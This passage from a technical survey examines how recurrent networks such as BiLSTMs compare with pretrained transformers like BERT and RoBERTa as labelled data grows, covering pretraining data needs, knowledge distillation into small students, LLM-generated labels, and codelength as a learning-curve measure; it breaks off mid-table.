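The embeddings close 38% of the accuracy gap on Yelp, 35% on sports and 21% on electronics. With 90% of the reviews the gaps are much smaller, and the embeddings close about a third of each.

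The BiLSTM with RoBERTa's embeddings was also twice as wide, with 512 units in each direction instead of 256. Wang, Khabsa and Ma measured the two changes separately only on the largest training sets. On Yelp the embeddings added 0.65 points and the extra width 0.12, and on each Amazon set the embeddings added about 0.4 and the width 0.04. If the proportions are similar with 1% of the data, most of the gain there also comes from the embeddings.

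The outputs of BERT's upper layers help a recurrent classifier much more. In the GLUE experiment by Arora and colleagues, a BiLSTM scored 17 points higher on MNLI with BERT's vectors than with random ones. But a transformer produced those vectors, so the result combines the effect of pretraining with that of attention.

ELMo avoids this problem because it is recurrent. It came within 5 points of BERT on SQuAD, but in the GLUE experiments of Wang, Hula and colleagues it raised a BiLSTM's average by only 2.3 points. That comparison understates ELMo's benefit, because the baseline BiLSTM already used ELMo's pretrained word component and the classifiers were trained on top of a frozen network. Pretraining helps recurrent networks, but how much it helps depends on how they use it.

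### How much text pretraining needs

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compares RoBERTa-Base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words, with twelve RoBERTa networks known as the MiniBERTas. An earlier project had pretrained the MiniBERTas on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books.

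To test what the networks represent, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues froze each one and trained a small classifier to read features such as parts of speech from its output. They estimated that fewer than 20 million words of pretraining text were enough for 90% of the attainable improvement.

Another test, BLiMP, needs no labelled training data. It consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one place. A network is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The networks learned most kinds of agreement between 1 and 10 million words, but needed up to 100 million for questions that link distant words. At 100 million words they were within 9 points of human performance, and training on 30 billion words raised scores by only 6 more points. Even RoBERTa-Base never learned some contrasts, such as that "Nobody read more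 than two books" sounds better than "Nobody read at least two books".

On most of the five SuperGLUE tasks that Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues tried, by contrast, fine-tuned performance improved fastest beyond 1 billion words and was still rising at 30 billion. They concluded that grammar is probably necessary for these tasks, but that most of the recent progress on them came from other knowledge, such as common sense.

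The evidence that models need billions of words is weaker than the evidence about grammar. Only RoBERTa-Base was trained on more than 1 billion words, and its training data also included news and web pages, which the other models' data did not, so its lead may come partly from more varied text. The plots also rescale each task to run from 0 for the worst network to 1 for the best, so they show when gains occur but not how large they are.

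The BabyLM Challenge, a competition first held in 2023, has since shown that much less text can be enough. Entrants pretrain networks on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers chose the larger limit because children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report the first year's scores, including an average over ten GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks after fine-tuning:

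| Network | Pretraining text | BLiMP | Fine-tuned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | about 30 billion words | 87 | 79 |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million | 85 | 78 |
| Best of the organisers' baselines | 100 million | 75 | 70 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80 | 74 |
| Best of the organisers' baselines | 10 million | 63 | 62 |

ELC-BERT is a transformer that combines several recent improvements to BERT's design. On the fine-tuned tasks, it scored 8 points higher than the baseline trained on the same 100 million words, and only 1 point lower than RoBERTa-Base, which was trained on 300 times as much text. So the MiniBERTa curves probably overstate how much text a network needs, since they cover only one design.

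The near-tie is limited evidence, however, because the organisers removed every example containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus. This filter favours networks with little pretraining, since a larger corpus should teach rare words and the facts that go with them. The finding that learning common sense takes billions of words could still be correct.

Extra computation also makes up for some of the missing text. The first BabyLM challenge let entrants train on the same words as often as they liked. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that average scores in the second rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training. Entrants are now limited to ten passes over the text, but computation is still unrestricted, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

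More pretraining text doesn't always improve fine-tuned scores at this scale. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) describes a network built from layers of xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM. With ten times as much pretraining text, its average on tests without fine-tuning rose from 29.5 to 36.5, but its fine-tuned average fell from 57.4 to 56.7. The two versions also had different training settings, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for these changes.

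### Recurrent and transformer networks with the same pretraining

In *BabyHGRN*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024) pretrained five networks, each with 300 to 360 million parameters, on next-word prediction using the same 10 million words. The transformer and a plain LSTM effectively tied on BLiMP, scoring 62.6 and 62.3. Three newer alternatives did better, with Mamba scoring 64.4, xLSTM 64.7 and HGRN2, another recurrent design, 67.1. Haller and colleagues chose each network's learning rate and stopping point by its benchmark scores, so small differences in score mean little.

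All five scores are poor. ELC-BERT, a transformer, reached 80 with the same amount of text, so other details of design and training made more difference here than recurrence did. The networks were also very large for such a small corpus, and all reached their best scores within five passes over it.

For the competition, Haller and colleagues enlarged HGRN2 to a billion parameters and fine-tuned it on the challenge's classification tasks. It scored 63.0 after pretraining on 10 million words and 69.1 after 100 million. BabyLlama, a transformer, scored 63.3 and 69.0. Training a second HGRN2 to imitate the first raised the scores to 65.8 and 70.7. This comparison is less well controlled than the one on BLiMP because HGRN2 was trained on web text that Haller and colleagues had selected themselves.

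One transformer moves ahead with much more pretraining text, but transformers in general do not. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) pretrained four kinds of network on the same Wikipedia articles, about 5 billion tokens, and tested factual recall by having each network rank possible endings for sentences such as "The capital of Uganda is".

| Network | Parameters | Facts recalled | Parameters, larger version | Facts recalled |
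|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (transformer) | 209M | 28.0% | 355M | 30.4% |
| LLaMA (transformer) | 208M | 31.0% | 360M | 34.4% |
| xLSTM (recurrent) | 247M | 28.1% | 406M | 30.7% |
| Mamba2 (state-space) | 172M | 28.6% | 432M | 32.1% |

LLaMA has the best factual recall at both sizes, but GPT-2, which is also a transformer, does no better than xLSTM. The two transformers differ about as much as LLaMA and xLSTM do, so factual recall depends on design details rather than on whether the network uses attention. The networks differ mainly on rarer facts. When the two names in a fact occurred together in more than about a thousand sentences, all eight networks recalled it between 79% and 89% of the time.

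Neither experiment includes fine-tuned GLUE scores for networks matched in both size and pretraining text. *MaBERT* (Kim and Park, 2026) comes closer. It compares 12-layer encoders built from Mamba layers, transformer layers or a mixture, all pretrained to fill in blanks in Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned on GLUE with five seeds. The scores below are from models pretrained for a tenth of the full schedule.

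| Encoder | CoLA | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba layers only | 40.1 | 87.8 | 79.6 | 74.5 |
| Transformer layers only | 42.8 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| Two Mamba layers, then one transformer layer, repeated | 57.4 | 90.4 | 86.7 | 80.9 |

The transformer beats the Mamba encoder by 5 points on MNLI and 7 on QNLI, both of which require comparing two passages. On SST-2, where single words are often enough to determine the answer, it leads by only 1 point. Mamba layers have more parameters than transformer layers, so size can't explain the transformer's lead. But the Mamba layers appear to read only from left to right, which is a disadvantage when filling a blank that depends on words on both sides. A BiLSTM reads in both directions, so this result may exaggerate the weakness of recurrent networks.

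The mixture beat both pure encoders on CoLA by a wide margin. Its 1.3-point lead on MNLI is within the variation between seeds. After the full pretraining schedule, the mixture scored 67.6 on CoLA, compared with 52.2 for a BERT with the same pretraining. About half of this lead disappeared when Kim and Park removed two additions that affect how the mixture handles padding and summarises a sentence, so mixing the layers does not explain the whole lead.

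Networks with the same architecture can also differ in what they learn to predict during pretraining. BERT fills in blanks, whereas ELMo, LLaMA and most recurrent models predict the next word. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained transformers of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens with each method. Filling in blanks eventually gave better results on sentence classification (SST-2, MNLI and QQP), but next-word prediction was ahead for roughly the first 24 billion tokens. Starting with next-word prediction and then switching to blanks worked better than blanks alone. Part of the gap between BERT and a recurrent model such as ELMo may therefore come from the prediction task rather than the architecture.

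### How much size contributes

Size is the weakest explanation for the gap. The GLUE paper's BiLSTM has roughly 75 million parameters in its recurrent layers, about two-thirds as many as BERT-Base, but scored 16 points below BERT-Large on MNLI. With 1% of the Yelp reviews for training, RoBERTa-Large scored 1.6 points higher than RoBERTa-Base, which has less than a third of its parameters. A BiLSTM trained from scratch on the same 1% scored 7.5 points lower than RoBERTa-Base. With 90% of the reviews, the two RoBERTa models differed by 0.4 points.

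Extra parameters seem to help mainly by letting a network learn more during pretraining. Christoph and colleagues found that larger networks recalled 2 to 4 points more facts, and that the gain came from the less frequent facts. In *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models* (2025), Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues pretrained LLaMA-type networks of 17, 58 and 91 million parameters on between 2 and 160 million tokens, then fine-tuned them on seven GLUE tasks. The smallest network stopped improving at about 64 million tokens, while the other two kept improving.

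The final differences between network sizes were small. With 160 million tokens of BabyLM text, going from 17 to 91 million parameters raised accuracy from 78.2% to 81.7% on QNLI and from 85.2% to 86.8% on SST-2. On MNLI all three networks scored about 34%, no better than guessing among three labels. Yang and colleagues' networks were smaller and had less pretraining text, yet scored above 70% on a simplified version of MNLI, so the problem probably lies in the fine-tuning procedure. Paraskeva and colleagues used settings that earlier work had chosen for the 58-million-parameter network, which may also explain why the largest network gained so little.

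### Efficiency with text and efficiency with labels

The BabyLM papers use "sample efficiency" for how well a network learns from a limited amount of unlabelled text. A network can be good at this without being good at learning from few labelled examples, and vice versa. BabyLM entries, the MiniBERTas and Kim and Park's encoders were all fine-tuned on a single training-set size per task, usually the full set. Each score is therefore one point on a learning curve, mostly near the right-hand end.

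The challenge measured the networks only on full training sets, where differences between models are usually smallest. On Yelp, the accuracy gap between RoBERTa-Large and the BiLSTM falls from 9 points to 2.5 as the training set grows. Even if ELC-BERT matches RoBERTa-Base when both have all the labels, it could fall well behind when both have 500.

Yogatama and colleagues drew learning curves over labelled examples for a pretrained transformer and a pretrained recurrent model of similar size. BERT levelled off sooner than the ELMo model on both tasks, which suggests that it needed fewer labels, and it also reached a higher final score. However, the two models differed in their pretraining task and in the layers added on top, so architecture may not be the reason. A cleaner test, not among the experiments above, would pretrain an LSTM and a transformer of equal size on the same text with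 the same prediction task, then fine-tune both on growing labelled subsets.

Similarly, Wang, Khabsa and Ma trained no transformer from scratch in their Yelp experiment, so they could not check whether one with RoBERTa's size and architecture would match its accuracy after 6 million labelled reviews. If it did, the remaining 2.5-point gap between the BiLSTM and RoBERTa-Large would be due to architecture or size, even though pretraining explains most of the gap on small training sets.

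## Experiments with distilled student models

A BiLSTM trained on a few hundred labels scores far below BERT. Either a network of its size and design cannot represent a good rule, or the labels do not contain enough information to learn one. Distillation helps distinguish these explanations because it trains the same small network on a large model's answers, which can be far more numerous than human labels.

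### The procedure

Researchers first fine-tune a large model, the teacher, on labelled examples of the task. They then run it on a transfer set, a collection of texts that need no human labels, and record its logits for each text. Logits are the scores, one per label, that the softmax function converts into probabilities. Finally, they train a small model, the student, to produce the same logits.

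Tang and colleagues used a squared-error loss. For M transfer texts x₁ to x_M it is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert z^{T}(x_j) - z^{S}(x_j)\rVert^2$$

where z^T(x) is the teacher's list of logits for a text, z^S(x) is the student's, and the double bars mean adding up the squared differences over the labels. Tang and colleagues could have added the ordinary loss on the human labels, but in preliminary experiments the student did best without it. The human labels therefore influenced their student only through the teacher.

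The student's error rate depends on two things. Every text that the student gets wrong is either one that the teacher also gets wrong or one on which the two disagree. If D is the share of texts on which they disagree, then

$$\text{teacher's error} - D \;\le\; \text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} + D$$

More human labels reduce the teacher's error. More transfer texts, or a student that can represent more, reduce D.

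### Why logits carry more than labels

A teacher model's output gives a student more information than a label does, because it also ranks the wrong answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW, which a good classifier is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but far less likely to mistake for a carrot. Suppose the logits for the three answers are 6, 2 and −8 (invented numbers). The softmax gives the BMW 98.2%, the truck 1.8% and the carrot less than one in a million, so the difference between the truck and the carrot would have almost no effect on a student trained on these probabilities. Hinton and colleagues divide all the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities become 72%, 26% and 2%.

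They also show that matching logits is a special case of this method. If v_i is the teacher's logit for answer i, z_i the student's, N the number of answers and T the temperature, then at high temperatures the gradient of the loss with respect to z_i is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N T^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

provided that each model's logits average zero for every example. Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient of the squared-error loss.

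With two labels, as in SST-2, there is only one wrong answer, so all a soft output adds to the hard label is the teacher's confidence. "I loved the movie" is clearly positive, while "The movie could have been better" is ambiguous. If 60% of people would call a sentence positive, labels from 25 people would estimate that figure only to within about 10 points, whereas one good soft output gives it directly.

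Hinton and colleagues tested how much information soft outputs carry by removing every picture of a 3 from the transfer set of a handwritten-digit classifier. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after the researchers adjusted one output weight, which they tuned on the test data. In speech recognition, a network trained on 3% of the data classified 44.5% of the test sound frames correctly with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft outputs. The same network trained on all the data with ordinary labels reached 58.9%.

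Fine-tuned BERT models pass on less information beyond the chosen label, because they are almost always certain. *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah, 2019) reports that the variance of BERT-Large's two probabilities on film reviews averaged 0.249, where complete certainty would give 0.250. A student trained only on the teacher's chosen labels came within 0.1 to 1.2 points of one trained on the teacher's logits and internal vectors. Most of the benefit on these tasks must therefore come from the number of texts the teacher labels, and less from the softness of its probabilities.

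### From BERT-Large to a BiLSTM

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on each full training set and distilled it into their small BiLSTM. They built the transfer set by altering the training sentences, making up to 20 versions of each SST-2 sentence and 10 of each example from the two larger tasks. Each word had a 10% chance of becoming a blank and a 10% chance of being swapped for another word of the same part of speech, and they cut a quarter of the results to fragments of one to five words.

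| Task (accuracy) | BiLSTM, labels only | BiLSTM, distilled | BERT-Large | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 94.9 | 49% |
| QQP | 86.2 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 61% |
| MNLI | 68.7 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 24% |

Distillation improves the BiLSTM by about as many points on MNLI as on SST-2, but the gap between the BiLSTM and BERT is more than twice as wide on MNLI. The BiLSTM can't compare the two sentences of an MNLI pair word by word as BERT does, and a larger transfer set would not change that.

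These results depend heavily on the transfer set. In a second paper, *Natural Language Generation for Effective Knowledge Distillation*, Tang, Lu and Lin (2019) kept the teacher and the student the same and changed only the transfer set. For one transfer set, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the task's own sentences and used it to generate 800,000 new ones.

| Training of the BiLSTM | SST-2 | CoLA (correlation) | MRPC |
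|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 87.6 | 9.5 | 69.4 |
| Teacher's logits on the training set alone | 88.4 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Plus 800,000 sentences altered by rules | 90.7 | 27.5 | 76.1 |
| Plus 800,000 sentences from online film reviews | 92.0 | 18.8 | – |
| Plus 800,000 sentences written by GPT-2 | 92.7 | 40.0 | 80.2 |
| BERT-Large | 94.9 | 60.5 | 85.4 |

Without a transfer set, distillation gained less than a point on SST-2 and MRPC and failed completely on CoLA. With a transfer set generated by GPT-2, it closed 60% to 70% of the gap on all three tasks. GPT-2 is pretrained, so some of the benefit of pretraining probably reached the student through the generated text.

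The second table is also relevant to the asymptotic error. A BiLSTM with one to three million parameters can reach 92.7% accuracy on SST-2, so some setting of its weights has an error of about 7%. The same network has a 12% error after training on 67,000 human labels. Much of that error therefore comes from what the network failed to learn rather than from limits set by its size and design. The distillation results on MNLI do not support the same conclusion.

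### Few labels and many

The experiments above used every available label. Wasserblat, Pereg and Izsak (2020), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Low-Resource BERT Distillation*, varied the number of labels on SST-2, fine-tuning BERT-Base on either 200 or 6,920 labelled sentences. SST-2 has 6,920 whole sentences for training, and GLUE's version has 67,000 examples because it also includes phrases taken from them. The researchers then used a million artificially altered sentences to distil BERT into two students. One was a BiLSTM with 685,000 parameters, and the other was an 80,000-parameter model that averages the word vectors in a sentence and passes the result to a small classifier. They report F1 scores.

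| Human labels | 200 | 6,920 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 83.5 | 91.0 | 7.5 |
| BiLSTM, distilled | 80.7 | 86.1 | 5.4 |
| BiLSTM, labels only | 63.1 | 78.8 | 15.7 |
| Word-averaging model, distilled | 79.1 | 82.0 | 2.9 |
| Word-averaging model, labels only | 62.8 | 81.2 | 18.4 |

As the number of labelled examples grows, distillation's advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 17.6 points to 7.3 for the BiLSTM. The gap between the distilled BiLSTM and BERT also widens, from 2.8 points to 4.9.

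The first change occurs because 200 sentences contain few of the words that express an opinion, so a BiLSTM trained directly on them improves a lot with each further label. The distilled BiLSTM is trained on a million sentences at both sizes, so extra human labels help it only by improving the teacher.

The distance from BERT grows because of what the teacher learns from the extra labels. With 200 labels, BERT has probably learned little more than which words and phrases sound favourable, and a small network can copy that well. With 6,920 it can also learn how negation, contrast and irony change a sentence's meaning, which is harder for a small network to reproduce. In the inequality above, the teacher's error falls but D rises. The results for the word-averaging model, which ignores word order, fit this explanation. Its distance from BERT rises from 4.4 to 9.0 points, and with 6,920 labels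 distillation improves it by less than a point.

The evidence that the BiLSTM falls further behind BERT is weaker than the evidence for the shrinking advantage. The test set has about 1,900 sentences, so each score has a standard error of nearly a point. With 200 labels, BERT was also trained for only 39 steps, few enough to leave it undertrained, and a better teacher might have widened the gap at that size.

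Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah found the same pattern with much larger test sets. They distilled BERT-Large into a BiLSTM with 13 million parameters, using the unlabelled part of each dataset. The datasets cover film reviews (IMDB), electronics reviews (Elec), news topics (AG News) and Wikipedia categories (DBpedia).

| Accuracy | Labels per class | BiLSTM, labels only | BiLSTM, distilled | BERT-Large |
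|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 500 | 61.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| IMDB | 12,500 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| Elec | 500 | 65.7 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| Elec | 12,500 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| AG News | 500 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| AG News | 1,900 | 89.7 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| DBpedia | 500 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | 5,000 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.2 |

With 500 labels per class, the distilled BiLSTM matches BERT-Large on all four datasets. With more labels, BERT-Large scores 0.1 to 1.5 points higher. The advantage over a BiLSTM trained on labels alone falls from about 28 points to 2 on IMDB but stays at 4.6 on AG News.

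### The failure on grammar

Wasserblat and colleagues also tried CoLA, the test of grammaticality, with 1,000 labels. BERT-Base scored 56 and both students scored 10. They conclude that tasks that depend mainly on the meaning of words are easy to distil, while tasks that depend on sentence structure need an architecture like BERT's.

This must be right for the word-averaging student, because "The girl is reading" and "Girl the reading is" have the same average. But a BiLSTM takes word order into account, and the one that Tang, Lu and Lin distilled with GPT-2's sentences reached 40 on the same task. The two experiments differ in several ways, since Tang, Lu and Lin's teacher had 8,500 labels and their student was up to four times as large. But within their experiment, changing only the transfer texts raised the score from 0 to 40.

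The transfer texts need to include both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The teacher judged 89% of the sentences from online film reviews grammatical, compared with 70% in CoLA's own training set, so a student learning from them saw few ungrammatical ones. Altering words by rule produces plenty of ungrammatical sentences, but their errors are often crude, unlike the subtle ones that linguists collect. Wasserblat and colleagues made their million sentences by replacing words, which may explain part of their failure. The architecture probably explains part of it too, since even the best distilled BiLSTM is 20 points behind BERT-Large.

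### A teacher at chance

Distillation can't work if the teacher has learned nothing. When Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah reduced the labels to 100 per class, BERT-Large still did well on the two topic datasets, but its accuracy on IMDB and Elec was 50%, no better than guessing.

To fix the teacher, the researchers continued BERT's pretraining on the text of the reviews, without labels, and then fine-tuned it on the same 200 labelled reviews. Its accuracy rose to 87.7% on IMDB and 89.9% on Elec, and the distilled BiLSTMs reached 87.8% and 90.1%. The 200 labels had therefore contained enough information. A score of exactly 50% is also typical of failed fine-tuning runs, so longer training might have fixed the teacher too.

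### Pretraining the student or distilling it

A small model can also be pretrained directly. Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, built 24 small versions of BERT with 4 to 110 million parameters. For each one, they compared pretraining and then fine-tuning it against distilling BERT-Large into the same network from random starting weights. All the students were transformers, so the results apply to BiLSTMs only by analogy.

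Pretraining beat distillation where good transfer texts were scarce, by 12 points on average on MNLI and by 8 on RTE. For both tasks, the transfer set had 1.3 million sentence pairs, partly from other datasets because suitable pairs are hard to find. For Amazon book reviews, Turc and colleagues had 8 million unlabelled reviews of the right kind, and distillation did better by 3 points.

Pretraining the student and then distilling the teacher into it worked best in every case. The two methods complement each other even when they use the same text. Small models pretrained on the MNLI transfer pairs and then distilled on those pairs scored 2.2 points higher than small models pretrained on them and then fine-tuned. Pretraining only the word embeddings gave less than a quarter of the benefit on MNLI, which is consistent with the partial gains BiLSTMs got from RoBERTa's embeddings on customer reviews.

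Turc and colleagues also kept the number of labels fixed at 50,000 and varied the number of transfer reviews. A student with 110 million parameters needed all 8 million reviews to match the teacher, and was 4 points behind with 1 million. A pretrained student with 11 million parameters matched the teacher with 5 million reviews. The kind of text also mattered. When 1.7 million Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the reviews, distillation from random weights did 1.8 points worse than training on the 50,000 labels alone.

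In a follow-up, *XtremeDistil* (2020), Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah found diminishing returns from adding transfer data when training a student to find names in text in 41 languages. The student's average F1 was 82.7 with 0.7 million transfer examples, 84.5 with 1.4 million and 85.9 with 7.2 million. The first doubling added 1.8 points, and later doublings added about 0.6 each on average.

### Where distillation stops helping

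*Performance-Efficiency Trade-Offs in Adapting Language Models to Text Classification Tasks* (Aina, Voskarides and Blanco, 2022) has the most detailed sweep over the number of labelled examples. It covers 11 training-set sizes, doubling from 20 to 20,480, on four datasets of reviews, questions and news. The teacher was BERT-Large, and the students were smaller pretrained BERTs with 11 to 110 million parameters. The transfer set always had 10,000 texts.

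Distillation usually improved the small models with up to 10,240 labels, but the benefit shrank as training sets grew and was gone at 20,480. Aina and colleagues suggest that distillation helps only when the transfer set is much larger than the teacher's training set. At 20,480 labels, a student trained directly on the labelled texts had twice as many texts as one trained on the teacher's outputs, and its labels came from people. Distillation therefore stopped helping beyond about 10,000 labels partly because the transfer set had a fixed size. It still helped on SST-2 with 67,000 labels, where the transfer set was more than ten times as large as the labelled set and the student had no pretraining of its own.

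Distillation also helped less reliably when there were few labels. Below 160 labels on five-star Yelp reviews, BERT-Large did worse than a BERT with 41 million parameters, so it made a poor teacher. Aina and colleagues instead appended "All in all, it was" to each review and trained the teacher to complete it with a word that stood for the rating, such as "terrible" or "great". With fewer than 320 labels, this beat ordinary fine-tuning, and a distilled student with 11 million parameters did about as well as BERT-Large. They kept the best of four runs by validation accuracy, and with 20 labels the validation set was just as small, so the scores for the smallest training sets are rough.

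### How to count the data

A distilled student's learning curve can be plotted against human labels, but it is not the curve of a network learning from that many examples. Wasserblat and colleagues' SST-2 results show the difference:

| Model | Human labels | Sentences it trained on for the task | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, labels only | 200 | 200 | 63.1 |
| BiLSTM, labels only | 6,920 | 6,920 | 78.8 |
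| BiLSTM, distilled | 200 | about 1,000,000 | 80.7 |

The distilled BiLSTM needs less than a thirtieth as many human labels as the ordinary one, but it trained on about 145 times as many sentences. Someone who has to pay for labels should compare the models by label count. That comparison treats teacher and student as one system, so the horizontal axis must include every label that either of them used, including validation labels. A study of how quickly a BiLSTM learns should instead count sentences and hold the teacher fixed while varying the transfer set, as Turc and colleagues did with their transformers.

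BERT generalised from the 200 labels with the help of its pretraining, and the distilled BiLSTM then learned to copy BERT. The BiLSTM's score is therefore not evidence that a small recurrent network generalises well from 200 examples.

Even the number of transfer texts can understate how much labelled data a student depends on. Hinton and colleagues' speech network trained on 3% of the recordings, but its soft outputs came from a model trained on all of them. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) isolates this effect using teachers that memorised a fixed set of examples and their answers. Students that trained on the teachers' soft outputs for only some of those examples also learned something about the answers to the others. A distilled student's n is therefore the number of labels its teacher used, however few texts the student trained on.

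### Large language models as teachers

Since about 2024, the teacher has often been a large language model that labels texts by following a written instruction, so training the student requires no human labels, though people still have to label a test set. The horizontal axis of the learning curve then shows the number of texts that the large model labelled.

A distilled student's learning curve tends to flatten near the teacher's score. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), GPT-4o sorted news articles in four languages into 17 topics, and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, was trained on its labels. GPT-4o's F1 against human labels was 0.72. The student reached 0.68 with 1,000 articles, 0.70 with 5,000, and within 0.01 of the teacher with 15,000, after which the gains levelled off.

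Whether machine labels can replace human ones depends on the quality of both. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) trained four BERT-type student models to pick out tweets about specific security threats. Students trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher than those trained on 1,497 labels from Llama 3.3. Increasing the number of Llama labels to 11,451 reduced the difference to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, and the students then scored about as well as Llama itself had on similar tweets.

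The larger training set gave better results in an experiment with a more subjective task. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Models trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28, outperformed models trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The advantage disappeared when GPT-5.2 judged comments by answering one question instead of the two that the human annotators answered.

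The human labels differed greatly between the two studies. Two security experts labelled each tweet, and Kurniawan and colleagues discarded the tweets on which the experts disagreed. One crowd worker labelled each TikTok training comment, and such workers often disagreed. A model trained on a few thousand noisy labels is easier to outperform than one trained on a few thousand clean ones.

A teacher's mistakes also do more harm than the same amount of random label noise. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a ModernBERT-based classifier with 395 million parameters on up to 2,818 short messages that a Qwen model had written and labelled, such as support requests to route to a department. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing 20% with the wrong answer that a trained model scored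 highest lowered it by 7.4. Language models tend to make the second kind of mistake because they repeatedly confuse the same categories. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is large. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that discarding uncertain machine labels, or combining several from the same model, recovered only 60% to 75% of the accuracy lost by not using human labels.

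Khan and Misri also measured a full learning curve against a much simpler model, a logistic regression on counts of words and letter sequences, with no pretraining.

| Machine-labelled examples | 143 | 564 | 1,413 | 2,818 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT, accuracy | 74.3 | 79.8 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
| Logistic regression, accuracy | 52.6 | 71.3 | 81.8 | 85.9 |
| Data ratio | 5.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | above 1 |

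The accuracy gap shrinks from about 21 points to 1. The data ratio also shrinks, whereas it grew on the Yelp reviews. Part of the reason may be that one model wrote both the training and the test messages, so the same telltale words recur in both. The encoder took only 12 update steps on the smallest training set. Training it there for as many steps as on the full set added only 1.9 points, so most of the rise along its curve comes from the extra examples. A fitted power law gives the encoder a final accuracy of 99.9%, but a second language model agreed with only 96.5% of the test labels, which is another sign that such extrapolations are unreliable.

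Student models can also outperform their teachers. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a large model wrote example texts for each label in many languages, and small multilingual models trained on them. Training on as few as 50 of these texts made the small models better classifiers than the large one, and training on all of them gave an average advantage of 10 points. The large model was evidently better at writing a text to fit a label than at labelling a given text. The small models learned from its texts rather than its classifications, so its accuracy as a classifier did not limit theirs.

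Where some human labels exist, a BERT-type model is no longer the best choice of teacher. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compared BERT-type encoders with large language models, using 500 labels per task, and measured how much of the gap to published, specialised methods each closed. Fine-tuned encoders closed a median of 59%. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters closed 97% after light fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added weights. It beat the best encoder on 9 of 13 tasks and lost on none.

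## Codelength: measuring a whole learning curve with one number

Codelength adds up a model's losses along the whole learning curve, so comparing two models doesn't require choosing a training-set size, as the accuracy gap does, or a target accuracy, as the data ratio does. It is the number of bits needed to transmit a dataset's labels using a model that learns from the labels already sent. The faster the model learns, the fewer bits it takes to send the remaining labels.

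### A sender, a receiver and one model

Suppose a sender has 800 film reviews with their labels, positive or negative, and a receiver has the same reviews without labels. Sending each label as a yes or no takes one bit, or 800 bits in all. If both have the same model, they can use fewer bits. When the model gives the correct label a probability of p, information theory provides a code in which that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 99% takes 0.01 bits, one with 50% takes 1 bit, and one with 1% takes 6.6 bits.

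The receiver can't train the model because only the sender has the labels. Sending the trained weights instead would take far too many bits. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out that a million 32-bit weights take up about 200 times as many bits as the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

Prequential coding, which Blier and Ollivier adapted from older work in statistics, avoids this problem by having both sides train the network. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any model. Both sides then train the same network on those labels, with the same settings and random seed, so they end up with identical weights. The sender uses this network to encode the next block, the receiver decodes it, and both retrain on everything sent so far, repeating these steps until no labels remain.

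If there are K possible labels, the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θ_s is the network trained on the first t_s examples, the codelength is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} -\log_2 p_{\theta_s}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The network has not been trained on the labels in the block it encodes, so each block's codelength is the network's average loss on unseen examples times the number of examples in the block. In the invented example below, a pretrained model and a small one each encode the 800 labels in four blocks.

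| Labels sent | Labels trained on | Pretrained model, bits per label | Cost in bits | Small model, bits per label | Cost in bits |
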